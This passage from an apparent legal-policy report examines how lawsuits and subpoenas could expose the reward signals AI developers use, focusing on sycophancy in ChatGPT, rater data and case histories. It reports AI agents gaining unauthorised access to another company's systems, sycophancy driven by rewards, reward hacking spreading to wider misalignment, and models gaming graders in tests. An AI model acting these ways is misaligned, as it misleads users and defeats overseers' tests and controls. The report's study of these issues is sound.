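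Florida also uses OpenAI's April 2025 admission about disingenuous answers. PPC Land connects the admission with a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is weak evidence of sycophancy because many questions deserve a yes. A better test would be to ask ChatGPT the same question in versions that imply opposite opinions and count how often its answer changes to match the implied opinion.

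On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI, using the same outside lawyers. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the complaints, so they do not represent eight independent investigations. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was not, especially for children. They also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent.

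A deception case needs different evidence from an injury case. The states must compare what OpenAI told the public with the facts, but may not need to prove that a reward signal caused anyone's death. A failed sycophancy test from a week when the company was advertising ChatGPT's safety would be powerful evidence even if nobody could explain the failure. The nine suits, including Florida's, are in different state courts, so judges could disagree on whether OpenAI must hand over such tests.

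### Federal demands

The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots' effects on children in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. The reported topics do not include engagement or reward signals, though a file on a safety incident may well show how the company trained the model involved.

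### What California learned before it sued

California's dispute with OpenAI shows how much an investigation can reveal before trial, and how much a company can withhold. It began after AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorised access to another company's systems in July 2026. Fifteen attorneys general, including Alabama's, signed a letter demanding transparency about the incident, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served subpoenas and then sued in November.

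The California Attorney General's *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* reports that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state got this figure within about four months of the incident, without first filing a complaint. A "loss of control" could mean anything from a blocked attempt to open a website to a serious intrusion. An investigator would need OpenAI's definition, the total number of tests and a record of each case to interpret the figure.

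California says OpenAI refused to provide detailed information on all the incidents. It describes the company's response to its subpoenas as public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, OpenAI gave the state a count of the incidents but almost none of its internal records about them. This is one side's account of an unfinished dispute, and OpenAI may have had reasonable objections, since details of security failures could help attackers.

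The same could happen with a subpoena about rewards. OpenAI could confirm that it uses thumbs-up clicks, or even give their current weight, without producing the tests and messages that led to it. The states that investigated TikTok for more than two years eventually obtained internal presentations and employees' messages, so a limited first response does not mean an investigation has failed. Now that California has sued, it can also seek the records through discovery.

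## Which records would show how a reward signal was chosen

Lawsuits against AI companies have apparently not made public any reward weights from a chatbot. But the cases over feeds and search show the kinds of records companies keep when they tune a system, and AI developers probably keep similar ones. The most informative would be a comparison of several training runs, together with the messages in which someone chose one of them. The comparison would show which alternatives the company had, and the messages might show why it chose the one it released.

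### The records an AI developer is likely to hold

| Record | What it would prove | What it could not prove | Closest counterpart in an earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater instructions | Which qualities the company asked raters to prefer | Whether raters complied, or how much their choices counted in training | Google's written guidelines for search raters |
| Samples of preference data, with disagreement rates | Which answers raters or users favoured, and how consistently | Why they favoured them | The click records Google must share with rivals |
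| Reward components and weights | What the training code increased, and how much each part counted | Why anyone chose those numbers, or what the model learned | Facebook's points for likes and comments, known from a leak |
| Comparisons of training runs | Which alternatives the company had, and what each would have cost | That the person who chose had read them | Testimony that Google considered click data for its base Gemini models and decided against it |
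| User-test dashboards | What the company could see of users' reactions before release | That a good number caused the release | Meta's test of hidden like counts, which cut time spent by 0.29% |
| Launch reviews | Who approved a version, by what criteria and over which objections | Reasons that nobody wrote down | The planning document for Instagram's "Take a Break" reminder |
| Team targets | What managers wanted | That the target ever became part of a reward | Zuckerberg's 2015 email about raising time spent by 12% |

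These records are much more useful in combination. If there is a target but no matching weight, the target may never have reached the engineers. A weight with no target behind it may be one engineer's guess. If managers set a goal for return visits in October and someone added a reward for return visits in November, the dates would suggest a connection, though a lawyer would still want a message that mentions both. The parties can also dispute whether a figure was a target, as with the 2022 figures that Meta called milestones.

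The row on training runs has the weakest counterpart. Google's witness described a decision about data but gave no set of results that outsiders could compare. The versions from which OpenAI reportedly picked its April 2025 update are a better parallel, but the public knows about them from journalists rather than through discovery.

### What rater records can show

Instructions to raters affect what their ratings mean. For the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), researchers asked 3,603 people in five countries to compare chatbot answers using their own opinions, not an external rubric. A company could instead tell raters to apply its own rules. If raters favoured flattering answers, the instructions would show whether the company had asked for something close to flattery or had only accepted the raters' taste.

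Samples of the raters' choices can show that the reward itself favored flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) compares answers that agree with a user's false belief with answers that correct it. If raters choose the agreeing answer in 60% of such pairs, then under the Bradley-Terry formula the reward model scores that answer about 0.41 points higher (the natural logarithm of 60/40).

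Shapira and colleagues proved that when training pressure is light, sycophancy rises if answers that agree with the user tend to get higher rewards. Under heavier pressure, a few flattering answers with extremely high scores can matter more than the average, so an expert would want to see the full range of scores. The proof covers an idealised form of training, but in the experiments, higher rewards for agreement were common and changed the model's behaviour in every set-up tried. Testing for this would require only a sample of prompts with false premises, rather than every comparison the company has bought, so a judge might well find the request proportionate.

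Disagreement rates are harder to interpret. If two raters disagree on 30% of pairs, the cause may be a real difference of opinion, low confidence or careless work, and *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) says these are difficult to tell apart. The researchers recorded how people read the answers and found that re-reading was associated with agreement, and long, looping reading paths with disagreement. Few companies are likely to have such data.

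Individual raters are also inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that the typical rater in PRISM, the public dataset with the question about South Africa's president, gave conflicting scores on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they had rated. In another dataset, PluriHarms, the figure was about a third. A company that found such a rate in its own data would have reason to doubt that its reward model captured a stable preference, and an internal report of the rate would help show what the company knew.

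Raters who work under the same conditions can all lean the same way, so a low disagreement rate doesn't prove that the data is good. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that the usual checks, which look for raters who disagree with the rest, won't remove a bias that all the raters share. A lawyer should therefore ask for each rater's choices separately, with names removed, along with the date and the version of the instructions. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that a choice between two answers discards much of what the rater thought of each, so even these records would be incomplete.

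### One weight and two possible winners

The following example is invented. A user asks a chatbot about a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for expected thumbs-up, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The developer combines the two scores using a weight, w:

reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × thumbs-up

| Answer | Quality | Expected thumbs-up | Reward at w = 0.2 | Reward at w = 0.5 |
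|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | **0.74** | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | **0.75** |

The candid answer earns the higher reward only when w, the weight on thumbs-up, is below one third. At one third, both answers earn 0.70. The threshold is lower than one half because the flattering answer gains 0.4 on thumbs-up and loses only 0.2 on quality. A manager who had approved a weight of 0.4 could truthfully testify that quality counted for more than thumbs-up, even though training would still have favoured the flattering answer.

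How much the chatbot changes depends on the strength of the training as well as the weight, w. In the idealised training that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(β × lead), where the lead is the gap in reward and β is the strength of the training. Suppose the chatbot originally flatters 20% of the time and β is 10. Training with w = 0.5 raises that share to 40%, while w = 0.2 lowers it to 10%. If β is 30, the share at w = 0.5 rises to 83%. Developers control β through the penalty for drifting from the earlier model, so an expert needs to know the penalty as well as w.

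The obvious place to look for w is the configuration file for the training run. If the company has lost the file, a detailed training log may be enough. For example, if the log records scores for the candid answer of 0.8 for quality, 0.5 for thumbs-up and 0.65 in total, w must be 0.5. Real rewards have more parts, so an expert would need more logged answers to separate them, but the method is the same.

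Version control software, which stores each change to a company's code, would show whose account raised w from 0.2 to 0.5 and when. That person may have been a junior engineer carrying out someone else's decision. A launch review or a message from the same week might identify who asked for the change.

What that person knew depends largely on which results they saw. If the change moved the chatbot entirely from the candid answer to the flattering one, a dashboard of user reactions would show expected thumbs-up rising by 80%, from 0.5 to 0.9, while a quality report would show quality falling by 25%, from 0.8 to 0.6. A manager who had seen only the dashboard could honestly have believed the change was a success. Data on who opened each file would help show which results a manager saw, and Meta had to produce such data for dozens of exhibits.

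The strongest evidence of knowledge would be a comparison of the runs at 0.2 and 0.5 that the manager received before choosing. If the company never trained a version at 0.2, nobody can have knowingly rejected it. A plaintiff might still argue that a careful developer would have tried a lower weight, but that is a negligence claim, and proving it depends more on expert testimony than on internal emails.

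### Three document requests

Lawyers drafting discovery requests could borrow wording from the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report*, part of its 2025 inquiry into AI companions. The order asks companies for the main metrics and thresholds they used to judge each version, the job title of whoever approved it, and their reasons for rejecting any safety measure they considered. It defines documents to include drafts, chats and version control systems, and research to include A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on different users.

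None of the order's 23 questions mentions reward signals or preference data. The closest one asks how the company "trained, fine-tuned, tested, red-teamed, audited, or analyzed" its model, which a company could try to answer with a page about reinforcement learning from human feedback. Georgetown Law listed similar open questions about the April 2025 update, including who was accountable for authorising it and what threshold it had to meet.

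Requests about GPT-4o could be more exact:

1. For each version of GPT-4o that OpenAI tested on ChatGPT users between 1 January and 31 May 2025, whether or not OpenAI released it, produce documents sufficient to show every reward signal in its training, the weight and scale of each signal, the strength of any penalty for departing from an earlier model, and the date and author of every change to these settings.
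2. For the same versions, produce the comparisons of training runs and user tests that employees consulted when choosing which version to release, including any results on sycophancy, answer quality, thumbs-up clicks and return visits.
3. For each version released, produce the launch review and the messages that its approvers sent or received in the 30 days before release about the choice or weight of a reward signal, any objection to it, or any alternative that OpenAI rejected.

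The first request uses the FTC's phrase "documents sufficient to show", so OpenAI could answer it with configuration files and their history instead of every email that mentions a reward. The first two requests include unreleased versions because those are the best evidence of a safer alternative. None of the three requests depends on knowing an internal name such as HH, which the plaintiffs would not have known without newspaper reporting.

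OpenAI would probably object that the weights are trade secrets. That is a good reason for a protective order but a weaker reason to withhold them. The third request is the most open to dispute because it could cover lawyers' advice, and a judge might limit it to a few named employees. If the plaintiffs could get only one request granted, the second would probably be best, since a comparison of versions often shows which settings differ.

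### What a reward model prefers

The quality score in the example may not be a neutral measurement. In practice it would often come from a reward model, and even the developer may not know exactly what that model rewards. Such a model may give higher scores to long or polite answers whatever their content, according to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026). If so, a low weight on thumbs-up clicks would not keep flattery out, because the quality score would already reward some of it.

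*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten public reward models on the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every item in its vocabulary as an answer, about 256,000 words and fragments for models built on Google's Gemma and about 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3. Models with similar training ranked the answers very differently. Asking for the worst thing instead also changed how the scores treated positive and negative words.

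Even if a company handed over every preference comparison it had used, an expert could not reconstruct the reward without knowing the base model. One developer trained two reward models on the same preference data, starting from different base models. The one built on Gemma ranked versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama preferred "Freedom". In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, and the difference between the two families persisted.

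One-word answers are very different from a conversation about someone's medication, so these results don't show how a commercial reward model treats flattery. They do show why an expert would want to test the reward model itself, which Rule 34 covers. The expert could write a few hundred pairs of answers that differ only in whether they praise the user, and see which answer in each pair scores higher. Researchers were still developing better tools in 2026. *RewardExplainer* (2026), for example, describes a system that learns from such altered answers to explain a reward model's biases.

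### Effects that nobody intended

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a case of an unintended reward. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch. The report traces the habit to a reward signal for "Nerdy", one of the personalities that users could select.

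Usage records provided the first clue. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. The company then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

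OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, yet the habit spread to other conversations at nearly the same relative rate. This may be partly because the company reused the model's outputs as examples for later training. It found many mentions of goblins in the examples for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause.

The written instructions for OpenAI's Nerdy reward asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor and probably did not mention goblins. A litigant who obtained them would have learned what OpenAI wanted, but they were poor evidence of what the reward favoured. To find that the reward favoured mentions of goblins, investigators needed the training outputs, the score that each reward signal gave them, and the examples reused in later models. An expert with the same records could test for flattery by comparing the scores of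 answers that agree with a mistaken user with the scores of answers that do not. OpenAI's audit therefore makes it harder for a developer to argue that such an analysis is impossible, although the company's own staff did it, with full access.

Other unintended effects are more serious than a verbal habit. In *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, thezvi quotes a paper in which Anthropic and Redwood Research, a research group, found that a model that learns to cheat in realistic training tasks can also become severely misaligned in other ways. A record of the rewards for those tasks would describe programming problems and not the wider misbehaviour, so a search of the company's files for that misbehaviour might miss the tasks that caused it.

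Good test results can also mislead. Højmark and colleagues used their invented documents to test honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. A version from late in training kept or broke its promise largely according to whether its documents described a grader that rewarded honesty or one that rewarded finishing the task. The documents affected an early version much less. A model like the late version could pass an honesty test before launch because it expected the test to reward honesty. The launch review would then be good evidence that the company had tested for honesty but weaker evidence that the model was honest. Saved copies of the model from different stages of training would let an expert check for this effect.

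### Published rules and actual rewards

OpenAI and Anthropic publish long descriptions of how their models should behave. These are useful in a lawsuit because they record what the company said it intended on a given date. But neither company publishes the rewards that are meant to produce that behaviour.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the Spec's "No other objectives" section commits the company to optimising responses for the benefit of users and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Litigants could use discovery to test the revenue commitment fairly easily, by looking for revenue among the reward signals and release criteria. The commitment about time is harder to test because it depends on what counts as beneficial. A company that rewarded longer conversations could say it believed they helped people, and a court would need to see whether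 and how it had measured that.

An earlier statement, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), has a similar loophole. It rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success but says the company pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, so a dashboard of return visits would not contradict it. A release decision in which return visits outweighed a failed sycophancy test would be much harder to reconcile with the post's claim that the company's goals are "aligned with yours". The invented reward with w = 0.5 might not break either promise as written, because a thumbs-up is neither revenue nor time.

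A model can depart from the Spec even if its developer rewarded the behaviour the Spec describes. OpenAI calls the document "an interface, not an implementation" and usually writes it to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models. Training may not yet reflect a new rule, may never have covered a situation, or may have accidentally taught the model the wrong behaviour.

OpenAI has also measured how often its models comply with its Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports that, across 596 short conversations, GPT-4o complied in 72%, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The researchers did not weight the conversations by how often they occur or how much they matter, and they judged an old model by newer rules, so a plaintiff's lawyer would be wrong to say that GPT-4o broke the rules 28% of the time. A result from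 OpenAI's own tests in spring 2025, against the Spec in force at the time, would be far better evidence.

Anthropic makes a stronger claim for its constitution, which it treats as the "final authority" on Claude's behaviour. All other training should be consistent with it. Anthropic also warns of a "gap between intention and reality" and says that some of its specialised models do not fully fit the constitution.

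Someone has to decide how much each part of a constitution counts towards the reward. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) turned Claude's constitution into a list of separate behaviours that a judge could score, each with an adjustable weight, so that changing the weights could change a model's priorities without changing the text. The list has more items for helpfulness and avoiding harm because the constitution discusses those at length. If every item had the same weight, the length of a passage would therefore influence the reward, which the constitution's writers may not have intended. This outside experiment does not show how Anthropic itself turns the constitution into a training signal. To find that out, an investigator would need samples of the rankings that Claude produces from the constitution, the instructions it was given for ranking, and any weights that Anthropic applied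 afterwards.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models on conflicts between principles and found contradictions and ambiguities in existing specifications. When two rules conflict, the reward determines which one prevails, even if nobody at the company noticed the conflict. Later rewards can also override a clear rule. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) found that training a model on a written constitution at best made it slower to learn forbidden behaviour that later training rewarded.

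In a deception case, a published document can contain the company's promise, but internal records are needed to show whether the company kept it. In an injury case, the published document may help show that the company recognised a danger. For example, the rule against sycophancy in OpenAI's Model Spec is evidence that OpenAI considered sycophancy a fault before April 2025, but not that it knew its rewards were encouraging sycophancy.

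### When AI systems do the research

AI systems already do some of the work that produces these records. Codex searched for the source of the goblins, and Claude ranks possible responses for use in training. For the Model Spec tests, models such as GPT-5 helped write the questions and scoring rubrics. At least one researcher reviewed each question, and GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers.

In some ways, an automated grader leaves a better record than human raters, who usually record only which answer they prefer. The grader that Guo and Wolfe describe scores each answer from 1 to 7 five times, with a written explanation each time, which produces 2,980 explanations for one model on 596 questions. If the company had kept the exact version of the grader, an expert could also change its instructions and see which scores change. That experiment can't be run on human raters who have left the company.

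An AI judge's explanation is a reliable record of what the judge wrote, as an employee's email is, but an uncertain guide to why it preferred an answer. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it, and that its stated reasoning often does not match its final action. Changing one feature of the answer and grading it again is a better test of the reason.

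The harder problem is finding a human decision. Suppose an engineer tells an AI agent to find the mixture of rewards that brings back the most users each week without failing any safety test. The agent trains 200 small models and recommends w = 0.5, and the engineer approves it. Nobody at the company has discussed w, and the engineer may be unable to explain it under questioning. But the engineer chose what to maximise when instructing the agent. That instruction would be as revealing as Zuckerberg's email about time spent, and a lawyer who searched only for messages between employees would not find it.

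The third request above would also miss it, unless the request covered instructions to AI agents and the reports they returned. The agent's logs could show the other 199 mixtures and how each performed, which is more than most committees record about rejected options. But if no lawsuit was expected, the company could probably treat those logs as temporary files and lawfully delete them within days. Only the final weight, the engineer's approval and perhaps a short summary written by the agent would remain.

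## Whether discovery works as oversight

Even if an AI company keeps every record that would explain a reward signal, a court will see those records only if someone sues, asks for them and persists until the company hands them over. Zambrano's theory of discovery as a form of regulation is the best-developed argument that the public gains from this process. Its critics reply that discovery is expensive and that nobody can measure the gain.

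### Private plaintiffs as investigators

Zambrano notes that in areas such as employment, antitrust, civil rights and the environment, Congress passed broad statutes and left much of the enforcement to private lawsuits. Whoever enforces such a law needs information that only the regulated company has. An agency can subpoena it, so a plaintiff doing an agency's work needs a similar power, which discovery provides. Zambrano concludes that judges should compare the cost of discovery with the cost of an equivalent agency investigation, instead of looking mainly at how much money is at stake.

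On this theory, discovery has benefits well beyond the case. A company that expects opposing lawyers to read its emails has a reason to obey the law. Its managers may also learn something about their own business. Zambrano repeats the story of a New York lawyer who, while defending a company over a faulty product, learned that its safety and quality control systems "were a mess" and went to tell the chief executive. Other companies learn from the records too. In a 2005 case, shareholders challenged a $140 million payment by Disney to a departing executive. The court found Disney not liable, but Zambrano credits the records from the case with prompting reforms at Disney and its peers and informing new federal rules.

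Zambrano accepts that discovery can also force unfair settlements, discourage useful activity and embarrass a company over something legal. A manufacturer may lawfully decide that a safety measure costs too much for the few injuries it would prevent, but the calculation will look terrible in a newspaper. An AI developer that wrote down how much flattery it would accept from a model in return for better performance at mathematics would have the same problem. Zambrano thinks judges can already limit such harms with tools such as protective orders and the power to cancel excessive subpoenas. He also concedes that the cost of litigation and the bad publicity may explain some of the reforms better than the documents do.

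The theory depends on Congress having chosen private enforcement, so it does not directly cover injury claims under state law. Robin Effron, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, admired it but questioned whether a general theory of discovery can leave out so much litigation. This omission is a problem for AI because the suits most likely to reveal information about rewards, those over harm to ChatGPT's users, rest largely on state injury law. Copyright suits fit the theory well but have revealed almost nothing about rewards. Zambrano says that discovery has similar effects in mass injury cases but leaves the justification to later research. Without that justification, the argument for giving these plaintiffs especially broad discovery is weaker, though any documents disclosed are just as useful.

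Another part of the theory fits AI badly. Zambrano expects private plaintiffs to make better-aimed requests than an agency would, because many are employees, customers or competitors who know the business. But a grieving parent who sues OpenAI has never seen a training run, so an agency with its own engineers would probably ask better questions.

### Cost and pressure to settle

*The Centre Cannot Hold* (Beisner, 2010) makes the business case against broad discovery. Beisner, a lawyer who defends companies in large suits, wrote it for an arm of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The paper argues that plaintiffs make expensive requests to force a settlement whatever the merits of their claim. It cites a survey of trial lawyers from both sides in which 71% agreed that discovery is used as "a tool to force settlement". It also describes a federal housing regulator that spent $6 million, about a ninth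 of its annual budget, finding emails for a case to which it was not a party.

The two sides measure discovery costs against different totals, so their figures can both be right. Beisner cites estimates that discovery makes up 50% to 90% of the cost of litigating a case. Zambrano cites research in which the typical defendant's discovery costs came to 3.3% of the amount in dispute. In a hypothetical $1 million dispute, a defendant might spend $50,000 on the whole case, including $33,000 on discovery. Discovery would then be 66% of the cost of litigating and 3.3% of the amount in dispute. According to Zambrano, more than half of federal civil cases involve little or no discovery, and fewer than 5% involve high discovery costs. The technology cases clearly belong to that small group, so the 3.3% median is a poor guide to their costs.

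Beisner cites a survey of large companies, which in 2008 produced 1,044 pages for every page that became a trial exhibit. Groups that campaign to limit discovery designed the survey, and the ratio does not prove waste, since lawyers can't know beforehand which page will matter. Reviewing the unused pages still cost money, however. Beisner also cites a study of Chicago lawyers who said that in more than half of complex cases their opponents' discovery had missed significant evidence. That finding supports better-aimed requests more than fewer requests.

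The risk of losing, or of more testimony in open court, explains the timing of settlements by Meta, TikTok and Anthropic better than the cost of producing documents does. Technology companies settling to avoid the cost of discovery should settle early, before they have paid it. Meta settled with the states a week into a trial, when it had already paid for most of the discovery. TikTok settled with Alabama after the case had a trial date, and Anthropic settled with authors after a judge had ruled against it on the pirated library.

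The objection is more convincing for small companies. A developer with 20 employees might pay to end a weak claim because it could not afford to build a secure room for inspecting its training data. Judges can consider this when they weigh proportionality. But cost also keeps plaintiffs out of court. The *New York Times* can spend millions on its suits against AI companies, but very few people who think a chatbot harmed them could pay a fraction of that. Most need a lawyer who will work for a share of the winnings, and those lawyers look for cases with large damages.

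### Whether anyone can measure the benefit

In *Discovery and the Social Benefits of Private Litigation*, Stancil (2018) makes the more fundamental criticism that nobody can reliably judge whether a country has too much or too little discovery. To do so, someone would have to state the social goals precisely, measure how far discovery advances them, and weigh the result against everything else the money could buy. No one even knows how much securities fraud or job discrimination there is to begin with, so scholars tend to rely on their own politics instead.

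Stancil also points out that society has in effect hired private plaintiffs to act for it, although they act for themselves. A plaintiff's aims in discovery will match the public's needs only "by accident". The company producing the documents bears most of the cost, so the plaintiff has little reason to economise. Stancil also identifies less visible costs, such as excessive internal monitoring and managers who telephone when an email would be more efficient.

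Stancil was answering Stephen Burbank and Sean Farhang, who had criticised a 2015 rule change that limited discovery to what is proportional to a case. Zambrano, writing two years later, claims less than they did, calling the extra deterrence from discovery nearly impossible to measure and not arguing that the present amount is the right one. Zambrano may therefore be right that discovery regulates companies even if Stancil is right that nobody knows whether it does so at a reasonable cost.

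The AI cases support Stancil's argument about incentives. The publishers suing OpenAI have little need to ask about training rewards, and a family that accepts a good settlement is acting sensibly even if the public would have learned more from a trial.

The best reply to the point about measurement is that it applies to agencies as well. Nobody can say how much fraud an extra subpoena prevents, yet few people conclude that regulators should stop issuing them. It is easier to tell whether a company changed a particular practice after its records came out. Meta agreed in 2026 to hide like counts from users under 18, six years after its own tests and nine months after a court filing publicised them. The filing may well have contributed, but so did the prospect of a large judgment. OpenAI, by contrast, withdrew its flattering update within days, without any lawsuit.

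### The tobacco archive

Tobacco litigation is the best evidence that discovery can produce lasting public knowledge. Smokers began suing cigarette makers in 1954, and for about 40 years the companies almost always won. A leak came first, as it later did at Facebook. In May 1994 an anonymous sender delivered about 4,000 pages of documents from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. They included a 1963 memo in which the company's top lawyer, Addison Yeaman, wrote that nicotine is addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it.

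That August, the state of Minnesota and a health insurer sued the industry. Their lawyers pursued internal documents for nearly four years and won access to about 39,000 documents that the companies had withheld as privileged, partly through the crime-fraud exception. The companies settled in May 1998 for more than $6 billion, just before the jury was due to decide. The documents depository was open to the public and, according to Zambrano, held over 35 million pages. Other plaintiffs used it to build cases at much lower cost. In November 1998, a settlement with 46 states required the companies to put documents online, and the university in San Francisco opened a searchable archive in 2002.

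Researchers have since published more than a thousand studies based on the documents, covering subjects such as marketing to teenagers and the funding of friendly scientists. In 2000 an expert committee used them to show how the companies had tried to undermine the World Health Organization's work on tobacco. The organisation's 2003 treaty requires governments to protect their health policies from the industry's interests. Judge Gladys Kessler relied heavily on the documents in 2006 when she found that the companies had engaged in racketeering. Congress cited her ruling in the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco.

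It is harder to say how many people smoked less as a result, because smoking in the United States had been declining since the 1960s and cigarette prices rose sharply after the settlements. The archive also came late. Yeaman's memo was 31 years old when it leaked and 35 when the companies settled with Minnesota. Millions of people died from smoking during those 35 years.

For AI, the most useful part of this history is that Minnesota's lawyers sought public access to the documents as well as money. Others have copied them. In 2021, for example, the consulting firm McKinsey settled with state attorneys general over its work for opioid makers and agreed to publish its documents. A settlement with an AI company could include the same term, perhaps with a delay to protect current trade secrets. But an AI company's documents might not stay useful for as long as the tobacco documents did, because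 cigarettes changed so little that a memo from 1963 still described the product on sale in 1998.

### Evidence that stays sealed

Minnesota's depository was unusual. In *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids* (2019), the Reuters reporters Benjamin Lesser, Dan Levine and colleagues examined the 115 largest groups of defective-product suits that federal courts had combined over the previous 20 years. These groups contained nearly 250,000 individual suits over deaths and injuries. They found that judges had allowed the parties to seal evidence relevant to public health and safety in about half of the 115 groups. In 85% of those, which works out to roughly 49 groups, the judges gave no reason.

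The reporters presumably had to judge from the surrounding filings whether a sealed page was relevant to safety, so the figure of one half is an estimate. Some of the sealed evidence may have been harmless. The finding about missing explanations is more reliable, since the court file shows whether a judge gave reasons.

The reporters' main example of the harm secrecy can do is West Virginia's 2001 lawsuit against Purdue Pharma over its marketing of the painkiller OxyContin. The parties settled in 2004 for $10 million, and evidence about how Purdue had sold the drug stayed under seal while the opioid epidemic grew.

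Companies can answer that secrecy makes discovery work better. If a developer knows that only the other side's lawyers and experts will see its reward weights, it has less reason to fight every request. Zambrano partly agrees, and suggests that a company may also investigate itself more thoroughly when it expects the findings to stay private. But other companies can't learn from records they never see. Zambrano therefore wants judges to consider the effect on the whole industry before they approve a blanket protective order. In most cases nobody asks them to, because both parties want the order and no lawyer represents the public.

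The technology cases have been more open than the Reuters figures suggest, partly because both judges in the social media litigation resisted requests for secrecy. But these are famous cases with reporters in court, and a suit against a little-known maker of companion chatbots would probably attract less scrutiny.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's case against OpenAI shows that records can become public even when the plaintiff loses. Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now owns a competing AI company, first sued in February 2024 and moved the dispute to federal court a few months later. He accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning the nonprofit mission he had donated $38 million to support, according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026).

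In January 2026 the court unsealed thousands of pages. The technology newsletter Sources reported that the pages included partial depositions of Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and several former board members. The passages from Brockman's private notes drew the most attention. In September 2017 he had written, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Fortune (2026) reports that Judge Gonzalez Rogers quoted the notes in her order sending the dispute to trial.

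The trial added 11 days of live testimony from more than 20 witnesses, and hundreds of exhibits (Local News Matters, *The jury leaves us hanging*, 2026). On 18 May a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). The jury never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises, because it found that Musk had missed a three-year deadline (Fortune, 2026). Musk said he would appeal (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*).

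The case was filed too late, but it still produced all this evidence because the parties disagreed about when Musk had learned of OpenAI's plans. Gerrit De Vynck, a *Washington Post* reporter, told PBS (2026) that the judge ordered a trial partly to settle that question. Musk testified that he had read only the first page of some of the documents OpenAI sent him.

Others soon used the records. Florida quoted Brockman's diary in its own suit against OpenAI. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of labour, philanthropic and civic groups, cited the trial evidence in a letter asking California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to revisit the 2025 agreement that let OpenAI restructure. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) says the coalition wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of whether its board was independent of Microsoft. This resembles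 the process Zambrano describes, in which a private suit alerts a regulator to a possible problem. The letter was only a request, though, and does not show that Bonta acted on it.

The coalition's next letter concerned OpenAI executives' investments in Cerebras, a chip company that sells to OpenAI. The letter did not depend on the trial, because those investments came to light when Cerebras filed to sell shares to the public, as Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*.

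Musk's suit also shows how a plaintiff's claim limits what the public learns. He wanted to prove that OpenAI's leaders had put money ahead of their mission, so his lawyers collected messages about money and control. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) said the messages showed a company consumed by power struggles. The extracts reported so far contain nothing about how OpenAI chose a reward signal.

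### Delay and the pace of model releases

The table measures the time from the first complaint to the first large release of internal records through the court.

| Case | First filed | First large release | Delay | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US v. Google (search) | October 2020 | September 2023, at trial | 35 months | Google lost; both sides appealed |
| Social media injury suits | 2022 | October 2025, at a hearing | About 3 years | First jury found Meta and YouTube liable; other suits continue |
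| Kadrey v. Meta | July 2023 | January 2025 | 18 months | Meta won on fair use |
| New York Times v. OpenAI | December 2023 | September 2026 | 33 months | Undecided |
| Musk v. OpenAI | February 2024 | January 2026 | 23 months | Musk lost |
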